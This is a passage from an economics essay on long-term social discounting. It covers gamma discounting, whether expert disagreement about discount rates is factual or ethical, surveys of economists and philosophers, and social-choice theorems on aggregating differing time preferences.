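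In Szekeres's numerical version of that model, with returns of 1% or 5% and η at 0.8, the discount rate for a small safe project falls from 2.65% at 50 years to 1.54% at 500. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about risky projects. A project that shares the market's risk has to match the market's average return, which in Szekeres's example is 4.65% over 200 years and rises with the horizon. Szekeres is right about that, and the restriction is important because few public projects have certain benefits centuries ahead. A government that discounted the average payoff of projects as risky as the market at the low rate for safe benefits would approve too many of those projects.

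### Gollier's later objection

In *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, Gollier later criticized the present-value rule for setting the discount rate too high. The paper drops the assumption that the uncertainty ends at once. Suppose a benefit is due in 60 years, and people in year 30 can borrow against it at the interest rate at that time. If growth is persistent, a prosperous year 30 brings high interest rates, so the benefit is worth little when people are rich. It is worth more if growth has been poor and people need the money. The benefit therefore works partly as insurance, and averaging its possible values leaves out the value of that insurance.

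The difference can be large. In one of Gollier's examples, η is 2, growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the long-run average is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Weitzman's method gives a 100-year rate of 2.51%, while the rate that maximizes expected utility is 1.68%. A pound in year 100 is worth about 8p today at the first rate and 19p at the second. The second rate depends heavily on the assumed uncertainty about average growth, which makes it fall linearly with the time horizon and become negative after 184 years.

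Gollier finds that the present-value rule is correct if everyone learns the whole economic future immediately, if consumption at the later valuation date is already certain, or if that consumption is unrelated to interest rates. Outside these special cases, the rule can fail whatever the utility function.

Gollier reports that the debate had not produced a consensus on whether declining discount rates are efficient. Most models with a persistent return or growth rate and a benefit that is certain do imply that the rate should fall, though they differ on how far. Buchholz also accepts declining rates, but thinks risk aversion or a simple slowdown in growth, among other arguments, justifies them better than Weitzman's argument does.

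### What survives when the disagreement is ethical?

These resolutions all concern facts about an economy, but they still involve value judgements. Vermeylen (2013), in *The consumption discount rate for the distant future*, argues that if humanity survives, the lowest possible growth rate of consumption per person in the distant future is zero. Under the Ramsey rule, the lowest possible discount rate is then δ. This is either the lowest δ in the population or the δ of whoever is evaluating the policy, depending on whose values the analyst adopts.

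Suppose two people agree about every economic fact. Both expect 2% growth and set δ at zero, but one sets η at 0.5 and the other at 3.5, which gives discount rates of 1% and 7%. An analyst who is unsure who is right might want to average in the same way.

Some of the steps carry over. Each person still has a definite view of how many pounds in year 100 are as good as a pound today. Persistence is no longer an empirical assumption, because an η of 0.5, if correct, will still be correct in 30 years. So if the analyst gives each view a fixed weight on today's pounds, the combined rate falls towards 1%, as Weitzman's does.

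The rest of the reasoning fails when the disagreement is about η. Weitzman's 18.4p was the average of 36.8p and 0.1p, the two contributions the present generation might make after learning the return on capital. No future event will reveal the correct η, so no one could later choose between two such contributions. The wealth effect also disappears, because the people of year 100 are equally rich whichever view is correct. In Gollier and Weitzman's example, a year-100 pound counted 1/403 as much in the 7% case as in the other because people were 403 times as rich.

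People's views about η don't change the market's terms either. If capital earns a guaranteed 3% a year, providing £1 in year 100 costs 5p today. Szekeres's point about what money can earn still applies to the cost, and the ethical disagreement is about whether that future pound is worth 5p today.

The most serious problem with extending Gollier and Weitzman's argument to ethical disagreement is that there is no longer a single utility function. They could compare a pound in one possible future with a pound in another because the same agent, with the same η, would be spending both. Two ethical views have no such common measure. The combined rate over 100 years is 1.7% if the analyst assumes that a pound today matters equally on both views, but 6.3% if the analyst assumes this of a pound in year 100 instead. The original puzzle therefore returns, because the answer depends on how the analyst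 compares the two moral scales, which no fact about the economy can settle.

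## Are the experts disagreeing about facts or about values?

Weitzman asked economists which "real interest rate" they would use for climate projects. Freeman and Groom point out that the economists could have read this as a question about facts or about values. The words "interest rate" suggest a forecast of what safe investments will earn, while the mention of climate change suggests an ethical judgement about how much future people should count. An answer of 2% could mean either, and Weitzman didn't ask for reasons. Freeman and Groom don't say which reading is right, but they show that the combined rate depends heavily on it.

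### Two readings of Weitzman's survey

If the answers are ethical judgements, surveying more people measures the disagreement more precisely but doesn't bring those who favour 1% any closer to those who favour 7%. The standard deviation is then the right measure of the spread, and averaging the discount factors makes the discount rate fall steeply over time, as Weitzman found.

If the answers are forecasts, the economists are all estimating the same quantity, the average yield on safe government bonds over the next H years. Time will show whose estimate was closest, and each extra forecast adds information. Suppose that the forecasts are unbiased, independent and equally accurate, with a standard deviation of σ. The uncertainty that remains after pooling n of them is the standard error, σ/√n, which shrinks as n grows. With many forecasts, the true rate is approximately normally distributed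 around the average forecast, r̄. When a rate r has a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the average of e^(−rH) is e^(−mH + s²H²/2). Putting in r̄ for m and σ²/n for s², and converting back to an effective rate, gives

R(H) = r̄ − 0.5σ²H/n

With 2,160 independent forecasts, the second term is less than 0.01 percentage points even at 400 years, so the rate is practically constant.

Economists read the same journals and use the same data, so their forecasts are not independent. Freeman and Groom allow for this by replacing n with an effective number of independent experts. They could not estimate that number from Weitzman's data, so they tried values from 1,000 down to 12. At 12, the whole survey is only as informative as 12 independent forecasts, and economists with neighbouring answers have a correlation of almost 0.99. Even then, the 400-year rate is 72% of the short-term rate,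 compared with 32% under gamma discounting. A pound in 400 years is worth roughly 600 times as much on the ethical reading as on the forecast reading.

Freeman and Groom applied both readings to costs and benefits that governments actually have to value.

| Present value of | Ethical reading (gamma) | Forecast reading (12 effective experts) | Constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from one more ton of carbon | $15.93 | $5.35 | $5.71 |
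| Decommissioning Britain's old nuclear power stations | £45.0bn | £37.6bn | £39.1bn |
| The same decommissioning, 50 years later | £13.4bn | £4.9bn | £5.3bn |
| Benefits of the London–Birmingham high-speed railway | £21.0bn | £12.9bn | £14.0bn |

The ethical reading triples the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from one more ton of emissions. It adds only a fifth to the cost of decommissioning the old power stations, because much of that spending comes soon.

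The near-constant rate depends on forecasting errors mostly cancelling out. Taken literally, the formula implies that enough independent forecasters could reveal the average interest rate of the next 400 years exactly. But economists could all be wrong in the same direction, because none of them can foresee an invention that nobody has made yet. In Freeman and Groom's model, errors are closely correlated only between economists with similar answers. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5 instead, 2,160 forecasts would be only as informative as two independent ones. With gamma-shaped uncertainty, the 400-year rate would then be about 1.8%, which is closer to gamma discounting's 1.27% than to the 2.9% that Freeman and Groom get with 12 experts.

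Many survey answers about the discount rate probably mix factual and ethical judgements. Suppose that half of a large group of economists favour a rate of 1% and the other half 3%, and that all of them set δ at zero. They might agree that η is 1 but expect growth of either 1% or 3%. Pooling their growth forecasts, if the errors are independent, gives a discount rate close to 2%, which makes a pound in 100 years worth 13.5p. Or they might all expect 2% growth but set η at either 0.5 or 1.5. They then have no differing forecasts to pool, and averaging their discount factors makes the same pound worth 20.9p. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they collect only discount rates. Freeman and Groom recommend treating the verifiable part of an ethical answer, such as expected growth, as a forecast, which makes the combined rate fall more slowly.

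Averaging also requires choosing a weight for each expert, even if the weights are equal. Freeman and Groom (2016), in *How certain are we about the certainty-equivalent long term social discount rate?*, imagine a panel that cannot agree on how much weight each of Weitzman's economists deserves. If the panel agrees only on the weighted mean, the social cost of carbon could be anywhere from $5 to $190 a ton. If it also agrees on the variance and two other measures of the distribution's shape, the range is still $13.60 to $46.10. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the weight on the lowest rates.

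### Asking economists about each component

In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked economists about each component of the discount rate separately. They identified 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals since 2000, and in 2014 they received usable responses from 197, including 185 who gave numbers. The questions concerned safe benefits more than 100 years away.

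| | Mean | Median | Most common answer | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.10% | 0.50% | 0% | 0 to 8% | 1.47 |
| η | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 5 | 0.85 |
| Growth (g) | 1.70% | 1.60% | 2% | −2 to 5% | 0.91 |
| Safe interest rate | 2.38% | 2% | 2% | 0 to 6% | 1.32 |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.27% | 2% | 2% | 0 to 10% | 1.62 |

Among these economists, opinion on pure time preference varies the most relative to its mean. Only 38% chose a value of 0.1% or less, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported a broad consensus for a value at or near zero.

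The figures allow a rough division of the disagreement into facts and values. With the other inputs at their means, a change of one standard deviation moves the Ramsey rate by about 1.5 percentage points for δ, 1.4 for η and 1.2 for growth. If opinions on the three inputs were unrelated, the value judgements, δ and η, would together account for about three-quarters of the variance in the Ramsey rate, and growth forecasts for the rest.

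However, most of the economists did not recommend the rate that the Ramsey rule implied. Their own δ, η and g implied 3.48% on average, over a percentage point more than they recommended, and the two rates matched for only 36 people. Some had lowered their rate because growth is uncertain, and others because they expected natural goods to become scarcer and more valuable. An economist whose δ was one point higher recommended a rate only about a third of a point higher. The weight that economists thought a government should give to ethics rather than to market returns was a better predictor of the rate they recommended. Those who would rely on ethics alone recommended a rate about two points lower than those who would rely on market returns alone. Four-fifths of the economists wanted some of each, with an average weight of 62% on ethics. So the experts disagree about facts, about values and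 about how much values should matter, and the last of these is also a value judgement.

Freeman and Groom's contrast between forecasts and ethical answers assumes that the ethical answers are not estimates of anything. Someone who believes δ has a correct value might treat 180 opinions about it as noisy measurements. The standard error of their mean would be only 0.11 percentage points, so the forecasting formula would make a δ near 1.1% almost certain and a δ of zero, the most common answer, extremely unlikely. This is hard to believe because, as with interest rates, the experts' errors could be shared. Forecasters can eventually compare their predictions with actual interest rates to learn how large their errors are and whether they are related, but nobody can check opinions about δ this way.

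Despite their disagreement, most of the economists found a discount rate of 2% acceptable. Drupp and colleagues asked each of them for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. For 77% of the economists, that range included 2%, and for 92% it included at least part of the interval from 1% to 3%. Fewer accepted Stern's rate of 1.4% (58%) or Nordhaus's 4.5% (31%).

Part of this agreement arises because each economist could accept a range of rates. The lowest acceptable rate averaged 1.12% and the highest 4.14%. An economist with that range would accept valuing a pound in 100 years at anything from 33p down to 1.6p. The survey also doesn't establish how to combine the answers. Drupp and colleagues see no accepted way to do so, and suggest 2% because more of the economists accept it than any other rate. At a constant 2%, a pound in 100 years is worth 13.5p, while the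 gamma formula, using the mean and standard deviation of the same answers, gives 22p.

### Philosophers

Economists have no special training in ethics, so the same team put the same questions to philosophers. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) report that 29 of the 46 philosophers they identified with expertise on discounting took part in 2016–17. Only 15 gave numbers, and 11 gave a discount rate. The average rate was 2.27%, the same as the economists', and all but one of the philosophers found 2% acceptable.

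The philosophers and economists arrived at similar discount rates from different components. *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that 64% of the philosophers set δ at zero, compared with 25% of the economists. The median η was about 1.3 among the philosophers and 1 among the economists. Under the Ramsey rule, these two differences offset each other if people are getting richer.

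The reasons differed as well. The economists mostly suggested technical extensions to the standard model, for example to handle uncertainty or the scarcity of natural goods. The philosophers more often questioned whether a model that only adds up well-being can represent rights and duties. One wanted a different η for wrongful harm to future generations than for other effects. The philosophers also disagreed among themselves. One wrote that time has no moral significance, while another wrote that people may, and sometimes must, give more weight to those "nearer and dearer" to them.

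Eleven answers are weak evidence that the two professions agree. Nesje and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the recommended rates, but a test on so few people would miss quite large differences. The philosophers most opposed to discounting may also have been the least willing to name a rate. In that case, the philosophers who did name one would resemble the economists more than philosophers in general do.

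The team ran an updated version of Nordhaus's DICE model to see what the answers imply for climate policy. The social cost of carbon in 2020 was $219 per ton of carbon dioxide with the philosophers' median δ of 0.075% and median η of 1.25, and $227 with the economists' medians of 0.5% and 1. Warming reached about 1.4°C by 2100 in both cases.

None of the philosophers held the combination of 0.075% and 1.25. When the team ran the model on each person's own pair of values and took the median result, the cost fell to $112 for the philosophers and $130 for the economists. The two professions still roughly agree, but taking the median of the results instead of the inputs cuts the cost by almost half.

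### Adjusting for risk

Drupp and Nesje's teams asked only about risk-free benefits. Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022), in *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*, asked whether governments should use different rates for projects with different risks. In early 2021 they wrote to 5,392 economists with strong publication records in any field. Of the 663 who completed the survey, 73% wanted rates adjusted for risk.

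Under the standard theory, a project's discount rate is the safe rate plus a premium proportional to how strongly its benefits rise and fall with the economy. A railway carries more traffic in a boom, so its benefits come when people need them least. A hospital may be most useful in a pandemic, when the economy is doing badly. Using plausible figures, Gollier and colleagues calculate that the rate should be 4.6 percentage points higher for railways than for hospitals, and 1.6 points higher for climate projects than for hospitals. The economists who favoured adjusting for risk gave average rates of 3.38% for railways, 2.79% for hospitals and 2.28% for climate projects. Their railway rate was only 0.6 points above their hospital rate, and their climate rate was below it.

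Facts and values are mixed here too. Economists can reasonably disagree about whether climate projects are risky. If fast growth is the main cause of high emissions, the projects bring the largest benefits when people are rich, but if the main danger is an unexpectedly sensitive climate, they bring the largest benefits when people are poor. Some respondents may have judged that these effects cancel out. Others may have lowered the discount rate for climate projects because they care about future generations or the environment, which Gollier and colleagues call a green bias. We can't tell from the averages how many respondents had each reason.

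The economists who wanted a single rate for every project disagreed about what to base it on. About a third would use the average cost of capital in the economy, 29% the government's cost of borrowing and only 14% the Ramsey rule. These are different quantities, so part of the spread in their answers reflects disagreement about what a discount rate should measure.

The average climate rate in this survey is well below the 3.96% that Weitzman found two decades earlier. Interest rates and growth expectations also fell over that period, which suggests that many economists base their answers partly on facts, although the two surveys used different samples and questions. Gollier and colleagues also see possible signs of convergence, because the standard deviation fell from 2.94% to 2.22%. But the mean fell proportionally more, so the standard deviation rose from about three-quarters of the mean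 to nearly equal to it. Under the gamma formula, the combined rate would still halve in about 46 years, as it does with Weitzman's figures.

More recent work mostly reuses these answers. *Meta-emulation* (2025) compares Drupp and colleagues' experts with published estimates of the social cost of carbon. It finds that the estimates assume too much impatience, which lowers their median by $21 a ton of carbon. Dong and colleagues' data on the public are not an independent check on the economists, because Dong and colleagues took people's answers about their own short-term choices and rescaled them to match the range of answers from Drupp's experts. The data can show who is more patient than whom, but the levels of δ and η come from the economists.

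### What agreement on 2% leaves open

Two people who reach the same discount rate from different components agree only for one forecast of growth. With 2% growth, the philosophers' medians in the DICE runs give a Ramsey rate of 2.6% and the economists' give 2.5%. If growth stopped, the rates would be 0.075% and 0.5%, and a pound in 100 years would be worth 93p to the philosophers and 61p to the economists. With 10% growth, the rates would be 12.6% and 10.5%, so the philosophers would value that pound less than the economists would.

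The difference is even greater when a model includes extinction, because the weight on later well-being depends on δ alone. Suppose humanity could continue forever with the same population and well-being each year. On the total view, with a constant δ, its whole future is worth 1/δ years of present well-being. That is about 1,330 years with the philosophers' median δ, 200 with the economists', and infinitely many if δ is zero. The two professions' estimates of the social cost of carbon differ by only 4%, but their values for the loss from extinction differ by a factor of nearly seven.

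The surveys' values for δ are also hard to interpret. Some respondents from both professions included the risk of human extinction, for which one economist suggested 0.2%, while others gave a purely ethical figure. The averages combine both kinds of answer, so using them in a catastrophe model risks the same double counting as using Stern's 0.1%. None of the surveys asked about population views, so they provide no evidence on whether experts think it matters if future people never exist.

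The surveys also can't establish whose values a government should use. Drupp and colleagues defend consulting specialists because specialists have thought about a complicated subject for longer than most people. They compare them with the experts who set interest rates on monetary policy committees. But a government usually gives those committees their goal, such as low inflation, whereas δ is part of the goal. Several respondents shared this worry. One economist said that economists have "very little special expertise" in knowing the right number, and a philosopher thought the rate should come from political deliberation.

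The average depends on which economists are surveyed. Drupp's respondents in Europe recommended a mean discount rate of 1.91%, and those elsewhere 2.60%. Only 16 of the 183 whose gender the team recorded were women, and only 14 worked outside Europe and the Americas. A more representative sample would better reflect the profession's views, but it would not show that the profession's values should bind everyone else.

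Governments still have to choose a discount rate. In November 2026 the British Treasury cut its main rate from 3.5% to 3%, after a review that Freeman and Groom led. At 3%, a pound in 30 years is worth 41p instead of 35p. According to the University of York (2026), the Treasury accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and will review the rate every five years to keep it in line with economic forecasts. Regular reviews can correct a mistaken growth forecast, but economic data can't show that a government has chosen the wrong δ.

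Surveying the public instead of experts still requires a decision about how to weight people. Dong and colleagues' average social cost of carbon is $31 a ton of carbon if every person counts equally and $34 if every country does. Weighting countries by their income, as a market would, raises it to $43. Weights that reflect how much more a dollar matters to poor people raise it to $55.

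## Can people with different time preferences share one discount rate?

Social choice is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one, including whether to count people, countries or incomes equally. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, treat pure time preference, δ, as the same kind of problem. They think δ has no correct value and that reasonable people can disagree about it, as they do about the death penalty. They therefore think economists should stop defending a favourite δ and look for one that represents everybody. Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser developed the underlying method in 2005, when they worked out how people with different δs would efficiently share an economy's consumption over time.

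### Dividing consumption between patient and impatient people

Suppose a planner divides total consumption among several people at every date. Person i has pure time preference δᵢ, receives consumption cᵢ and has a weight wᵢ in the planner's sum. At date t the planner maximizes

Σ wᵢ e^(−δᵢt) U(cᵢ)

The result is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Under the best division, an extra pound adds the same amount to the sum whoever gets it. With the standard utility function, an extra pound does c^(−η) units of good for someone who consumes c, so wᵢ e^(−δᵢt) cᵢ^(−η) must be equal for everyone. Solving for consumption gives each person's share of the total:

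sᵢ(t) = (wᵢ e^(−δᵢt))^(1/η) / Σⱼ (wⱼ e^(−δⱼt))^(1/η)

Putting these shares back into the planner's sum gives the group's weight on consumption at date t, which is proportional to

B(t) = [Σ (wᵢ e^(−δᵢt))^(1/η)]^η

This weight falls at the rate

δ*(t) = Σ sᵢ(t) δᵢ

So the group's δ is the average of its members' δs, weighted by how much each member is consuming at the time. As patient people's shares of consumption grow, the group's δ falls towards the lowest in the population. The table applies the formula to two people with equal weights, one with Stern's δ of 0.1% and one with the 1.5% that Heal and Millner attribute to Nordhaus.

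| Year | Patient person's share (η = 1) | Group's δ (η = 1) | Patient person's share (η = 2) | Group's δ (η = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80% | 50% | 0.80% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.38% | 67% | 0.56% |
| 200 | 94% | 0.18% | 80% | 0.38% |
| 400 | 99.6% | 0.11% | 94% | 0.18% |

A higher η slows the decline because it makes unequal shares reduce welfare more. When η is 1, B(t) is the weighted average of the discount factors, which is Weitzman's rule applied to δ. The derivation therefore gives gamma discounting the ethical justification it lacked, but only when η is 1. It also assumes that everyone agrees on η, since no formula this simple exists when people disagree about η as well as δ.

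Heal and Millner put the group's δ into the version of DICE that the US Environmental Protection Agency had used to estimate the social cost of carbon. At every η from 1 to 3, the resulting cost lay between those given by Stern's δ of 0.1% and Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%. As η rose, all the costs fell and the absolute gap between them narrowed, but the relative gap remained large. Even at an η of 3, Stern's δ gave a cost 74% higher than Nordhaus's.

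### What the bargain assumes

In the model, δ is a person's preference about when to consume. Someone with a high δ accepts a small share in year 200 because consumption that late means little to them. But in the climate debate, δ is a judgment about how much other people's well-being should count. An economist who thinks people living in 200 years should count for little isn't asking for a small share of consumption at that date, and won't be alive to receive it. No government could arrange the exchange in the table, except perhaps between family lines that pass on both their wealth and their δ.

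Even as a bargain, equal weights favour the patient person. In the table, the impatient person starts with half of all consumption and gets less than half in every later year, so a fixed half share would suit them better. If both people started with claims to half of each year's output and traded in a market, the impatient person would trade later consumption for earlier consumption. With an η of 1, the market outcome corresponds to weights proportional to δ, or 1 to 15 here. The group's δ in year 100 would then be 1.20% instead of 0.38%. Jackson and Yariv (2011) make the related point in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that adding up discounted utilities without first putting them on a common scale gives patient people extra weight.

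Extinction doesn't fit the bargain, because afterwards there is no consumption to divide, and a patient person can't buy an impatient person's share of survival. Before then, someone who cares about the far future could compensate someone who doesn't with goods today for agreeing to a costly safety policy. The formula doesn't require this compensation, so following it can make the impatient person worse off.

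When an outcome is the same for everyone, the planner's sum becomes a plain average of discount factors, whatever η is. This creates a difficulty for catastrophe models when η is above 1. The standard utility function is then negative at every level of consumption, which would make extinction an improvement, so a modeller has to add a constant for the value of being alive. People can't trade this constant, so the plain average applies to it. With an η of 2, the two people in the table would share one discount rate of 0.56% for extra consumption in year 100 and another of 0.38% for being alive at all.

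The choice of weights also matters more for extinction than for carbon. Under the total view's 1/δ formula, humanity's whole future is worth 1,000 years of present well-being at a δ of 0.1% and 67 years at 1.5%. The average of these two values is 533 years with equal weights but 125 years with the market's weights.

### Plans that the group later abandons

A falling discount rate can make a group reverse its decisions. Suppose a group averages the discount factors of two people who discount well-being at 1% and 7% a year. The group must choose between one unit of well-being for everyone in year 50 and two units in year 80.

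| | Person at 1% | Person at 7% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged today: one unit in year 50 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Judged today: two units in year 80 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Judged in year 50: one unit now | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judged in year 50: two units in 30 years | 1.48 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Today the group plans to wait for the two units, but in year 50 it takes the one unit instead, although neither person has changed their mind. Both dates are now so distant that the person who discounts at 7% hardly cares which is chosen, so the person who discounts at 1% decides. By year 50, the person who discounts at 7% cares a great deal. If the group weighs both people equally each time it reconsiders, it switches about seven years before the earlier benefit is due. A government that averages this way will repeatedly plan sacrifices for the future and then not make them.

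Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem extends beyond averaging. They consider people who share a single stream of consumption, which suits a common fate such as extinction. They require the group to respect unanimity, preferring one stream to another whenever all its members do. They also require it to be time-consistent, meaning that its ranking of two streams doesn't depend on when they begin or on periods in which they are identical. If people's δs differ, the only smooth collective utility functions that meet both requirements are dictatorial, meaning they use one person's δ and ignore everyone who has a different one.

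Part of the proof relies on a 1960 theorem by Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a consistent group must discount at one constant rate. Jackson and Yariv then show that if this rate matches nobody's own rate, the group will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. The table illustrates this with two packages of changes to well-being, valued today by people who discount at 1%, 4% and 7%.

| Package | At 1% | At 4% | At 7% |
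|---|---|---|---|
| A: +0.4 now, −10 in year 50, +20 in year 100 | +1.69 | −0.59 | +0.12 |
| B: +0.8 now, −10 in year 50, +12 in year 100 | −0.85 | −0.33 | +0.51 |

If the group contains only the people at 1% and 7%, both want package A. The person at 1% values the large gain in year 100, while the person at 7% values the small gain now and gives little weight to the rest. A planner who averages their rates and discounts at 4% rejects the package, because at that rate the loss in year 50 still matters and the gain in year 100 is discounted too heavily to make up for it.

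Averaging people's discount rates works better when each option is a single reward at a single date. *Decreasing Impatience* (Chambers, Echenique and Miller, 2021) shows that, for such choices, only the geometric average of people's discount factors satisfies a few standard conditions and a form of time consistency. For people with constant rates, this means averaging the rates, so 1% and 7% give a constant 4%. But climate damage and human survival involve streams of costs and benefits, and the impossibility returns when unanimity is extended to such streams.

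Another solution is to drop the requirement that the group maximize expected discounted utility, the usual way of valuing risk. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers gambles over when a reward will arrive. Without that requirement, a group facing these gambles can respect unanimity, avoid a dictator and keep its rankings when every date is postponed. Roughly, the group finds the certain date that each person considers as good as the gamble, then averages those dates. This result, too, is for single rewards.

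In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, people chose payments on behalf of others who had different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition.

### Letting people's weights change

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion that collective choice must be time-inconsistent. They distinguish three properties:

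- Time consistency means that a plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out.
- Time invariance means that the group ranks future streams in the same way whatever the date at which it judges them.
- Stationarity means that, judged from a single date, delaying two streams equally never changes their order.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines stationarity with time invariance, but Millner and Heal argue that a group can be time-consistent without being stationary or time-invariant. The laboratory planners made one-off choices and never had to revisit a plan, so on this account the experiment tested stationarity. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá 2016) also finds that collective preferences can be time-consistent without being stationary.

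To stay consistent, the group has to change each person's weight over time. If person i starts with weight wᵢ, their weight in year T must be proportional to wᵢ e^(−δᵢT). In the example with discount rates of 1% and 7%, equal weights today become about 95% and 5% by year 50. The group then values two units in year 80 at 1.42 units in year 50 and keeps to its plan.

Millner and Heal defend changing weights with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally. Ada spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who comes back ten years later still treats their claims as equal, and so takes some of Bertha's savings to give to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already had her share. A time-consistent planner would let Bertha keep her savings.

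The defence is much weaker for decisions that span generations. Ada's weight falls because she has already enjoyed her money, but when a group shares a single outcome, impatient people get nothing extra early on to make up for their declining influence. Those alive in year 50 may not have been born when the planner set the weights, so giving the impatient among them 5% of the say is hard to defend as equal treatment.

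Millner and Heal recognize the difference. In their second example, a country discovers enough oil to last for generations, and its citizens disagree about how much to leave for later. Each generation will probably decide by weighing the views of those then alive, so time invariance is the more realistic assumption. An ethical planner could still be time-consistent by adding up the lifetime well-being of everyone ever born, with fixed weights. But that planner would have to discard the citizens' views about how much future generations matter, which an averaged δ is supposed to represent.

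Inconsistent plans may also be more stable than they look. *Discounting under Disagreement* (Heal and Millner, 2013) shows that its efficient plans are "renegotiation proof" even when the planner can't commit to them. In the earlier example, the person who discounts at 1% could refuse to let the group take the one unit in year 50, because that would harm them. This refusal protects the plan only if later changes need everyone's consent, which few governments require.

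The group can instead accept that it will be tempted to change course, and choose only plans that it won't later want to overturn. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) applies this approach to decisions about when to stop a process whose payoff is uncertain. The group in the earlier example would have to recognize that it will take the one unit unless it can bind itself, so it must otherwise give up the two units. The resulting plan is credible, though everyone in the group might prefer a plan that the group can't be trusted to follow.

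### Counting future generations' preferences

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, keep a constant δ and instead weaken the unanimity requirement. The impossibility theorem requires the planner to follow any preference that everyone alive today shares. Feng and Ke require this only when everyone in every generation shares the preference.

Package A shows why this helps. Today, people who discount at 1% and people who discount at 7% both want it. But for the people of year 50, it means losing 10 units at once and gaining 20 units 50 years later. Those who discount at 7% value the later gain at only 0.6 units, so they object. A planner who discounts at 4% can therefore reject the package without overruling everybody.

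In Feng and Ke's model, each generation lives for one period, cares about later generations' consumption, and passes its tastes and way of discounting on to its children. If everyone has the same utility function and the horizon is long, the planner's constant δ must be lower than that of the least patient person, which rules out few values. If people's utility functions differ enough that none is a combination of the others, which is the usual case mathematically, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person. A planner with a suitable δ can then give some weight to every person in every generation.

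Feng and Ke point out that the result supports a δ near zero, but it depends on the extremes of opinion. A quarter of the economists in Drupp and colleagues' survey set δ at zero. With even one of them in the population, a planner who had to be more patient than everyone would need a δ below zero, giving later well-being more weight than present well-being. The jump from the least patient person to the most patient one also comes from differences in people's utility functions, which may have nothing to do with their views about time.

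Extinction raises a further problem because the model has a fixed list of generations, while the existence of people in year 500 depends on the policy being evaluated. Asking for their agreement assumes either that they will exist or that merely possible people have a say, and the second assumption conflicts with a person-affecting view.

### The median, the average and the worst case

Using the median δ would avoid the inconsistency, since the group would adopt the median person's constant rate. That makes the median person a dictator in Jackson and Yariv's sense, though perhaps an acceptable one, because half the population is more patient and half less. In many elections, the median voter's favourite option also wins a majority vote.

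Voting on policies wouldn't produce this result, however. Suppose the people at 1%, 4% and 7% vote on the two packages in the earlier table. Those at 1% and 7% prefer package A to leaving things alone, so A wins and the median person loses. Those at 4% and 7% then prefer package B to A, but those at 1% and 4% prefer leaving things alone to B, so the majority votes form a cycle. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles exist whenever no majority shares the same rate, unless the available streams are severely restricted. A group could vote directly on δ and choose the median, but it would then reject some policies that most of its members want.

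Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, work out which ethical conditions lead to which rules. Suppose a policy lowers everyone's well-being, which would otherwise be constant, by one unit a year for 50 years and then raises it by one unit a year forever. If we scale people's valuations so that a permanent gain of one unit a year is worth 1 to everybody, the policy is worth +0.90 to someone with a δ of 0.1% and −0.06 to someone with a δ of 1.5%.

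A rule that ranks options only when every discount rate gives the same ranking can't rank them here. The policy passes under the average rule but fails under the worst-case rule, which uses the lowest valuation, −0.06. The opposite policy, with 50 years of gains followed by permanent losses, would also fail under the worst-case rule, because the patient person values it at −0.90. So the worst-case rule doesn't always protect the future. It favours streams that stay level, and Chambers and Echenique derive it partly from a preference for smoothness, which they interpret as fairness between generations.

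They also describe a compromise in which a planner considers several sets of weights on the rates and judges each policy by the least favourable set. If the weight on 0.1% could be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters, the policy would be worth at least +0.18, so the planner would accept it. The planner would reject it only if the range included weights on 0.1% below about 6%.

*Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) proposes a "variational" rule that lets a cautious planner trust some rates more than others. The planner adds a penalty to the valuation at each rate, then takes the lowest result. The penalty is zero for the most credible rates and larger for less credible ones, which makes the less credible rates less likely to determine the outcome. With a penalty of 0.1 on the 1.5% rate, the policy's lowest valuation rises from −0.06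 to +0.04, so the planner accepts the policy. If the planner respects unanimity among a panel of experts, only the experts' own rates can affect the outcome. But the penalties are in units of well-being, so a penalty that is decisive for a small policy could be trivial for a catastrophe. The rule is also time-inconsistent.

Caution and disagreement can push the combined decision in opposite directions. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm whose shareholders discount at different rates and which pays dividends once its cash reserves pass a certain level. In the paper's numerical examples, a larger proportion of patient shareholders raises that level, so the firm waits longer to pay. A planner who is more averse to uncertainty about the rates lowers the level, because caution gives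 more weight to the lowest valuations, which are those of the impatient shareholders. A planner who averages discount factors and then adds caution may therefore undo some of the patience that averaging produced.

### Planners who might change their minds

Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, doesn't combine people's rates at all. Each planner keeps their own view but admits that they may later adopt another, and cares now about what their future self will value. Jaakkola and Millner (2022), in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, build this idea into an optimizing climate model. In simplified form, a planner who holds view i values the future at

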